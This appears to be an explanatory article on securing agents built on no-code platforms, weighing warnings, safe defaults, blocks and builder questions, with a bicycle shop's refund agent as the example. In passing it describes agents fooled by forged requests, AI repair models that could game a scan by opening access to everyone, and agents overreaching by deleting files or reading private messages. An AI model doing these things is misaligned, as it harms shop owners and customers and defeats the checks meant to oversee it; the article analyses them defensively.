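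Once an owner reads a notice, detail helps. Li, Ho and colleagues, in *Remedying Web Hijacking*, studied Google's alerts to the owners of hacked sites. According to Help Net Security's *Solutions for the hijacked websites problem*, owners cleaned up 62% faster when the message included tips and examples of the harmful pages. But attackers compromised 12% of the cleaned sites again within 30 days, which the researchers link to the difficulty of finding the original cause. Deleting the fake pages removes the damage but not its cause, just as reversing one fraudulent refund doesn't stop the stranger from asking for another.

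Reducing the work may matter more than improving the message. *On the Theory and Practice of Vulnerability Remediation* (Mirian, 2023) reports that the share of flaws patched rose from 3% to 78% after changes that saved system administrators effort. Administrators patch machines for a living, so builders are unlikely to respond as strongly. But a card that opens the right setting with a sensible value filled in would remove several steps at which the shop owner might give up.

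### Fixes offered while the work is still open

Programmers respond best to advice that arrives as they write the relevant code. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues built warnings into a programming library for encryption (*Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, 2018). When a programmer used the library unsafely, it explained the mistake and showed secure alternatives next to the work in progress. In an online experiment with 53 participants, 73% of those who received the advice fixed their insecure code. They had a set task and no other distractions, so this is probably close to the best such advice can achieve.

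The timing of a warning can strongly affect whether people act on it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company first ran its bug-finding tool, Infer, overnight and gave programmers a list of problems. Almost nobody fixed any. Facebook then showed findings as comments during code review, just after a programmer had submitted a change, and the fix rate rose above 70%. The analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed.

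Programmers who saw a finding during review had just written the code and still remembered it, while those who got the overnight list had to leave their current work and return to something old. Programmers weren't randomly assigned to the two methods, and a bug in code that has run for a year without trouble may seem less urgent than one in a new change. Even so, a rise from almost nothing to 70% is too large to dismiss, and it supports showing the refund warning when the owner connects the payment service rather than sending a list at the end of the month.

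Tanaka and colleagues offer more recent evidence that a warning shown during normal work can prompt action. A warning from an automatic configuration checker prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions of the update delay for which security was the only known motive. These figures don't show how many programmers saw the same warning and ignored it.

Nearly all the participants in these studies were programmers or people who run computer systems. Only the website owners come close to no-code builders, and their trials depended on e-mail. Platforms that let people build agents without code do not appear to publish fix rates, so outsiders cannot tell what share of warned builders repair anything. The shop owner's repair may be simpler than a programmer's, since it may be a single switch with no code to adapt. But the owner cannot read the change as a programmer can, and lacks the automatic tests a programmer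 can usually run afterwards.

### Repairs written by AI

Agent-building platforms can offer automatic repairs. The platform passes the finding to a language model, the model edits the agent or its code, and the builder gets a message that the problem is solved. This removes most of the effort, which is the obstacle programmers complain about. But the builder can judge the repair only by a message from the system that made it.

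Evidence on how well this works for non-programmers is still anecdotal. In an experience report also called *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues describe building a code-analysis program with an AI assistant. When the program displayed its results incorrectly, they asked the assistant to fix the fault. Each attempt added hundreds of lines, including new error handlers and debugging panels, but none fixed the fault. They finally read the code themselves and found a simple mismatch between two parts of the program.

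In another of their projects, the assistant regenerated one component and changed how it signed users in, so other components that depended on it lost access. A shop owner who asked an AI to "fix the login warning" could likewise end up with a repaired setting and a broken order lookup. These are one group's experiences, and such failures may be rarer now because AI models have improved quickly. But the group got past the first failure by reading code, which the shop owner couldn't do.

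A platform that advertises AI repairs should report new faults along with successes. If a model removes the flaw from 90 of 100 agents but adds a different serious flaw to 9 of those 90, the advertised success rate would be 90% even though 19 agents are still unsafe (10 with the original flaw and 9 with a new one).

A model can try to repair an agent by changing what the agent is able to do, for example by making the refund tool wait for approval, or by just adding an instruction such as "Never refund a stranger". The instruction is easier to write and breaks nothing, but Tenable's test showed how easily a few messages can get past written restrictions. One of the 35 developers of agents at IBM interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) said of such written rules that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". A card should therefore never mark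 the refund flaw as fixed because of a new instruction.

Even professionals find these repairs hard to evaluate. The IBM developers lacked reliable ways to test whether their safeguards worked, and the safeguards often restricted the same freedom that made the agent useful. A builder with no code to read can still check four things:

- **What changed.** The card can compare the stored settings before and after: "Refunds: automatic → wait for your approval. Who can chat: no change." Software should produce this comparison directly from the settings, because a model's description of its own work may leave something out.
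- **Whether the attack fails.** The builder can send the agent a forged request and see what happens.
- **Whether ordinary work succeeds.** A few real questions from last week make a better test than "hello".
- **Whether there is a way back.** The platform can keep the previous version and restore it with one click.

The re-check should examine the setting as the platform applies it, since a setting can look right but do nothing. Tanaka and colleagues found a project whose configuration contained the line "default: 4" where Dependabot expected "default-days: 4". Anyone reading the file would have thought the delay was on, but Dependabot ignored the line. Programmers made that mistake, and an AI model that guesses a setting's name could make it too.

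### Requiring sign-in at the bicycle shop

The scan's most obvious recommendation for the bicycle shop is to require sign-in. Before the owner applies it, the card should show who would lose access:

> **If you require sign-in**
>
> 214 people chatted with this agent last month without signing in. They will need an account to use it again.
>
> 90 people e-mailed it. This change does not affect them, and they can still ask for refunds.

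The numbers are invented, but a platform could take real ones from its own records. The preview shows both weaknesses of the fix, which shuts customers out of the chat and leaves the inbox open. An owner in a hurry might still try the fix because the card lists it first.

The change should go to a draft copy of the agent, with a practice order and a payment service in test mode so that no money moves. The owner, or the platform on the owner's behalf, then runs the same four tests on each version:

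| Test | Before | Sign-in required | Refunds wait for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks for a refund in the chat | Paid | Refused | Waits for the owner |
| A stranger asks for a refund by e-mail | Paid | Paid | Waits for the owner |
| A customer asks about an order in the chat | Answered | Refused | Answered |
| A customer e-mails about a refund that is due | Paid | Paid | Paid after approval |

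Sign-in fails the second test, on safety, and the third, on the agent's job. A scan that checks only the authentication setting would still mark the finding as fixed. The owner should undo the change, and the card should then show the original finding again, because the chat is open again. Approval for refunds passes all four tests but adds some daily work.

One passed test proves little about a language model. An agent that falls for a forged memo 20% of the time still has about a 51% chance of resisting three in a row (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and about an 11% chance of resisting ten. A test of the approval step is much more informative, because the payment tool should hold the refund even when the model has been fooled. The platform can check this directly by making the agent request a refund and confirming that no payment goes out.

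Undo can restore settings, but it can't recover a refund that the agent paid before the flaw was fixed, or bring back a customer who found the chat closed on Saturday. That is a reason to test on the draft and to keep the preview short enough that the owner will read it.

### A better grade without a safer agent

Builders will notice which changes improve their grade, and some of those changes reduce no risk. The simplest trick is to disconnect the payment service, run the scan and connect it again. Withdrawing the grade after such a change defeats it. Other methods are harder to detect:

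- **Splitting the agent.** One agent reads the shop's mail and passes requests to a second agent, which pays refunds. A scan of either one finds nothing alarming, so the scan has to follow requests from agent to agent.
- **Setting a meaningless limit.** A refund cap of £100,000 satisfies a rule that asks only whether a cap exists.
- **Approving automatically.** The owner sends approval requests to the shop's inbox, where the agent reads them and replies "yes".
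- **Dismissing the finding.** The owner marks it as an accepted risk, and the card removes it from the grade.

Most builders who do this would simply want the red mark to go away, and the card shows them how. Few would intend to deceive anyone. One developer in Mirhosseini and Parnin's survey complained that update tools make less experienced engineers feel compelled to "keep things green". A shop owner who cannot judge the danger independently is even more likely to treat the colour as the goal.

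The same incentive applies even more directly to an AI model that makes the repair if the platform asks it to clear the finding and accepts a passing scan as proof. A model could have passed the early Lovable scan, as Matt Palmer described it, by adding an access rule that let everyone read everything. The platform can make this harder by hiding some of its tests from the model and using a separate check to determine whether the flaw is gone.

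If the builder dismisses a finding, it should stay visible with the builder's reason, and the platform should still count it as unrepaired in its own fix rate. Reporting the remaining danger in a unit the builder understands would also help. Suppose the owner caps refunds made without approval at £50 each and five a day. The card could then read "Strangers could take up to £250 a day. Before this change there was no limit." With a cap of £100,000 per refund, the card would read "up to £500,000 a day", and the owner would see at once that the agent had a better grade but was not meaningfully safer.

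## When to block, set a safe default or ask

A warning leaves the decision with the builder, who may dismiss it, misread it or find a way to get a green mark without fixing the problem. A platform can take over part of that decision. It can start every agent on a safe setting, limit what the agent can do, block publication until the builder fixes it, refer it to an administrator, have an AI model review the agent's actions, or ask the builder a question and configure the agent from the answer.

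| Response | Who decides | What a mistake costs | Route to an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe default | The platform, once for everybody | Little, because builders can change the setting | The builder changes it |
| Limit, such as a refund cap | The platform or the builder, in advance | A large but proper refund has to wait | The owner approves that one refund |
| Block until repair | The scan | A sound agent stays offline | The builder gives evidence that the platform can check |
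| Referral | An administrator | Days of delay, or a careless approval | The administrator allows it for one agent |
| Automated review | An AI model, each time the agent acts | A missed theft, or a customer turned away | A person overrules the model |
| Question | The builder | The builder loses money, and customers may lose their privacy | The answer is the exception |

### Defaults that people override

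A safe default adds almost no work for people if most of them leave it alone. Android apps give some idea of how many do. Since version 9, Android has required apps to encrypt their connections unless the developer chooses otherwise. *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,335,322 free apps, of which 565,910 targeted Android 9 or later. Of those, 84,060 allowed unencrypted connections through a settings file and 174,369 through an older switch. Some apps may appear in both counts, so at least 54% kept the safe default.

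Of 99,212 apps whose developers wrote their own settings file, 88.87% were less safe than they would have been with the default. In 8,935 apps, weakening the default was unnecessary because the servers they contacted already supported encryption. Another 1,609 apps contained a passage copied from an advertising library's instructions, which told developers to allow unencrypted traffic everywhere. The tutorial that recommends "No authentication" as a fix for an error message could spread that setting among agents in the same way.

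Android also let developers allow unencrypted traffic only to named sites. Developers chose this narrower exception in 35,072 apps and the blanket exception in 61,125. If a platform offers "turn off refund limits" beside "raise the limit to £80", many builders will probably turn the limits off, so the card should offer only the higher limit. A newly connected payment tool should hold every refund for approval until the owner sets a limit.

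### Google Play's repair deadlines

Google has required developers to repair flawed apps on a very large scale. Its App Security Improvement programme scans apps submitted to Google Play, its app store, and alerts developers to known flaws. A developer clears an alert by uploading a repaired version, which Google scans again. Google added deadlines in 2015, according to its *Android Security 2016 Year in Review*. Ninety days after the first notice, it blocks new apps and updates that still contain the flaw, but it leaves the old version in the store.

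Google lists 26 campaigns that set a deadline for fixing a flaw and 12 that only warn about one. According to the 2016 review, warn-only campaigns concern possible risks that may not endanger users immediately.

*App Security Improvements* (Mishra, 2017) reports that over 90,000 developers had updated over 275,000 apps. *Android Security Improvement update* (Mutchler and Kelly, 2019) puts the total at more than 1,000,000 apps from more than 300,000 developers, including 75,000 apps in 2018.

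These figures are a poor test of whether forcing developers to fix flaws works. Google did not say how many apps it had flagged, so nobody can calculate a fix rate. The totals combine campaigns with and without deadlines, and they include repairs that developers might have made anyway. They also imply that developers fixed roughly 650,000 apps in 2017, more than eight times the 2018 figure. One very common flaw or a change in counting could explain the difference.

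Refusing updates also pressures only developers who want to release one. An abandoned app stays available with its flaw. The bicycle shop's owner might not edit the agent for a year, so the same rule could have no effect on it. An agent platform has a better option because it runs the agents it hosts. When the deadline passes, it can pause the refund tool and leave the rest of the agent working.

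Google announced in 2016 and 2017 that it would block apps that failed to check a server's identity properly, a flaw that lets an attacker intercept the connection. Oltrogge and colleagues tested this block by submitting 18 flawed apps, as an honest developer might by mistake. Google accepted 16. It rejected one whose built-in browser ignored every security error, but accepted a version with the same code behind a testing switch. The other rejected app contained a faulty library that it never used.

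The researchers then analysed 15,000 apps from the store and found code with this kind of flaw in 5,511, although their tool could not tell whether the apps ever ran that code. A developer whose app passed Google's check could easily have thought its connections were safe. Blocking therefore makes a clean result more misleading if builders assume the platform would have stopped anything dangerous.

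### What administrators can enforce in Copilot Studio

A maker in Copilot Studio can dismiss the scan's warnings but not an administrator's rules. Those rules also cover some risks that the scan's documentation does not list.

| Maker's choice | Warning to the maker | What an administrator can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| No sign-in | Yes | Sign-in with a Microsoft account |
| Maker's credentials | Yes | A ban on them |
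| Sharing with everyone | Yes | A maximum number of people |
| Outgoing e-mail | No | No e-mail tool, or only some of its actions |
| Direct web requests | No | None, or only to approved addresses |

Microsoft (2025) announced that administrators could require sign-in for every conversation, or only when an agent tries to use a connection or carry out an action. The narrower rule would let anyone ask the shop's agent about opening hours but stop an anonymous visitor from triggering a refund.

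According to Microsoft, a maker who breaks an enforced sign-in policy sees an error banner and can download a spreadsheet that lists each violation. The maker can then turn on sign-in or take the spreadsheet to an administrator and ask for a policy change. Changing the policy is a crude way to make an exception, because loosening it for one agent can loosen it for others in the same workspace.

Microsoft is also extending enforcement to a risk that its scan already warns about. According to a notice reposted by itelio, an IT company, a feature scheduled for public preview on 24 July 2026 will let organisations stop makers from sharing agents that rely on unsafe credentials, including the maker's own. Enforcing this would probably stop the maker from sharing an agent like the shop's, which can use only the maker's credentials when it starts by itself.

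Microsoft suggests a "green zone" of personal workspaces where people can experiment with building agents without sharing them. Finished agents move to general use through a separate process, and Microsoft advises organisations to require reviews along the way. Makers can keep building while they wait for a review.

This assumes that the maker and the administrator are different people. The bicycle shop's owner is probably both, and could ban the use of the maker's credentials one day and lift the ban the next. A small business therefore needs an outside party, such as the platform or the payment company, to control the strictest limits.

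### Rules written in advance

Asking the builder can look like a fair compromise, especially if one answer settles many later decisions. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026).

Each participant supervised an assistant that proposed 18 actions over an imaginary day of e-mail, travel and errands. Eleven were needed to do what the person had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the request. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading the person's private messages.

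One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. Before the day began, the third group wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Rules in advance |
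|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests that participants approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, rules written in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The difference from automated review was not statistically significant after a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time participants spent writing the rules.

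Most of the rules put off the decision: participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under the "ask" rules, participants had to decide on 199 overreach actions, and they approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking any legitimate action, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for that category. They did not know what the assistant would try, so keeping the choice open must have seemed sensible.

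It is less clear why people with rules approved so much more. Selection could explain part of it, because cautious people who chose "never" saw no more requests of that kind. But even counting the automatic outcomes, 60% of overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who approved each action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study cannot test that.

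The automated reviewer did better than its group's result suggests. It could only allow an action or refer it, and it referred all seven overreach actions. Overreach got through in this test because participants approved nearly half of those referrals. If the reviewer had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the eleven necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. Eighteen scripted actions are too few to estimate how often such a reviewer errs.

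Overreach is also a broader category than harm. One of the seven actions was a phone call to confirm a flight, and at least 84% of each group approved it when asked, quite possibly because they liked the idea. No real money or data was at stake. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the gaps were even larger in the original random sample, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

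The experiment tested people supervising an agent, whereas a builder sets rules for requests that will come from strangers, often months later. Still, "Approve refunds myself", the repair recommended for the shop, is an "ask" rule, so preventing a stolen refund depends on the owner's attention, which weakens with repetition. A daily refund limit that no approval can exceed would protect the owner even when they approve requests carelessly.

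### The case against blocking

When a platform blocks every agent its scanner flags, false alarms stop sound agents from running. On the invented platform described earlier, the better scan flagged 120 flawed agents and 80 sound ones. Blocking them all would keep the 80 sound agents offline until their builders made unnecessary changes.

Some generally dangerous settings are necessary in particular cases. A policy that forbade both public access and maker's credentials would rule out the shop's agent, which needs both, no matter how well its owner had restricted refunds.

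Blocks also cause delays. Under Google's rule, a developer who has missed the deadline for fixing an old flaw cannot release an urgent fix for a new one without also fixing the old one. In a company, a block may last longer because the administrator is on holiday.

Finally, a builder who is blocked can switch to another tool. The shop owner's instructions fit on a page, and the owner could paste them into another tool the same afternoon, perhaps one with no scan. Nobody seems to have measured how often builders do this, so a platform should track how often builders abandon an agent soon after a block.

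A narrower block reduces all four problems. If the platform blocks only the refund tool, a false alarm delays some refunds, but the agent can still answer questions about brake cables. The owner also has less reason to move elsewhere.

### The case against asking

The shop owner cannot usefully answer "Do you want to use maker-provided credentials?" because the answer depends on what the login can do and who can reach it. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which of their data an agent could share in various situations, and found that people often permitted too much or too little. An AI model trained on such answers predicted people's choices with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when limited to high-confidence predictions. But a model that predicts people's choices perfectly will also repeat their mistakes, so its accuracy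 is weak evidence of safety.

A good question is about a fact that only the owner knows, such as the shop's largest normal refund. The platform then uses the answer to choose the setting.

A wrong answer may also harm other people. An owner can reasonably decide to risk £200 of the shop's money to save time, but has no right to accept a risk for the customers in the order database. Satisfaction surveys won't reveal this problem. In Yan's experiment, people in all three groups felt highly in control, including the group that blocked the least overreach.

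### Severity, certainty and reversibility

To choose between a warning and a block, a platform can compare their expected costs. Let *q* be the chance that a finding is a real flaw. Let *H* be the harm that a real flaw would cause if it stayed in place, minus the cost of repairing it, and let *B* be the cost of making a builder change a sound agent. After a warning, a share *a* of builders with a real flaw repair it, and a share *b* of builders with a false finding change their agent needlessly. A block makes all of them comply, so it costs less than a warning when

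*q*(1 − *a*)*H* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)*B*.

If builders can't tell real findings from false ones, *a* and *b* are equal, and the condition reduces to

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*B*.

A more persuasive warning moves both kinds of builder closer to what a block would make them do, but it doesn't change which response is better.

Suppose a finding is real 60% of the time, a real flaw causes £500 of harm, and a needless change costs £200. If builders can't judge the finding, the platform should block, because the expected harm (0.6 × £500 = £300) exceeds the expected cost of needless changes (0.4 × £200 = £80). If builders can judge it well, so that 90% repair a real flaw and only 10% respond to a false one, a warning is cheaper than a block. It leaves 0.6 × 0.1 × £500 = £30 of expected harm but avoids 0.4 × 0.9 × £200 = £72 of needless changes. The decision is better left to builders in this case because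 they have information that the scan lacks.

*H* is larger when the harm is severe or irreversible. Certainty is *q*. *B* is small when the builder can lift the block in a minute by supplying a fact. The platform has to include customers' losses in *H*, which builders might not do. The formula assumes that a block leads to a real repair and that the builder stays on the platform, so it somewhat overstates the case for blocking.

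In practice, a platform will rarely have good figures for all these quantities, but it can follow their direction:

1. If a default or a limit removes the danger and keeps the feature, apply it first.
2. If a severe flaw remains, the platform has confirmed it and nobody could undo the harm, block the dangerous action until the builder repairs it.
3. If the flaw would be severe but the scan is unsure, hold the action while the builder supplies a missing fact or somebody qualified checks.
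4. If the flaw is confirmed but the harm is moderate or easy to reverse, warn the builder. Add a deadline if other people bear the risk.
5. List everything else on the card without interrupting.

### The shop agent's four findings

The scan flags three things about the shop's agent from the earlier grading example: unlimited refunds, the owner's account and e-mail to any address. Copilot Studio's own scan would also flag the missing sign-in.

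| Finding | Severity | Certainty | Can anyone undo the harm? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds without approval or limit | Critical | Confirmed from settings | Rarely | Block unlimited refunds and publish the rest |
| E-mail to any address | Serious | Confirmed from settings | No, once data has left | Limit recipients and order look-ups |
| Owner's account | Serious | Confirmed, but its reach may be unclear | Partly | Warn, with a deadline |
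| No sign-in | Depends on the agent's tools | Confirmed from settings | Depends on the agent's tools | List on the card after the other repairs |

**Refunds.** The agent can go live immediately, with every refund held for approval. If the owner wants small refunds to go out automatically, they use the card to enter the largest normal refund and the most the shop could afford to lose in a day, and the platform enforces both limits. The platform also needs its own ceiling, in case the owner enters limits too high to be meaningful. To exceed that ceiling, the owner would have to go through the payment company, which can check the shop's real sales.

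**E-mail.** The agent has to write to customers, so a ban would defeat its purpose. The platform should instead restrict it to replies and let it look up only orders that match the sender's e-mail address. Without the second limit, a stranger could ask for other customers' addresses and receive them in the reply. If a stranger forges a customer's address, the reply goes to the customer. Stored settings should enforce both limits, because a model that interprets rules will miss some cases. Yan tested software that used a language model to sort tools into categories, and found that it failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

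**The owner's account.** An immediate block would shut the agent down, and setting up a separate account with the payment service could take days. Refunds and e-mail are already limited, so there is less danger left, and the platform can give the owner 30 days to set up the account. If the owner does nothing, the platform pauses the actions that use the broad login, starting with payments, but lets the agent keep answering general questions. An owner still waiting for the payment service could get one extension, with a new date on the card.

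**Sign-in.** Anyone can still open the chat, as the owner intended. A visitor can ask for a refund but cannot make the agent pay it without approval or above the limit. The chat has no sender's address to match, so it should look up an order only when the visitor gives the order number and the e-mail address on the order. The card can list public access as a fact about the agent. If the owner later connects a tool for issuing gift vouchers, the platform should hold that tool until it has a limit too.
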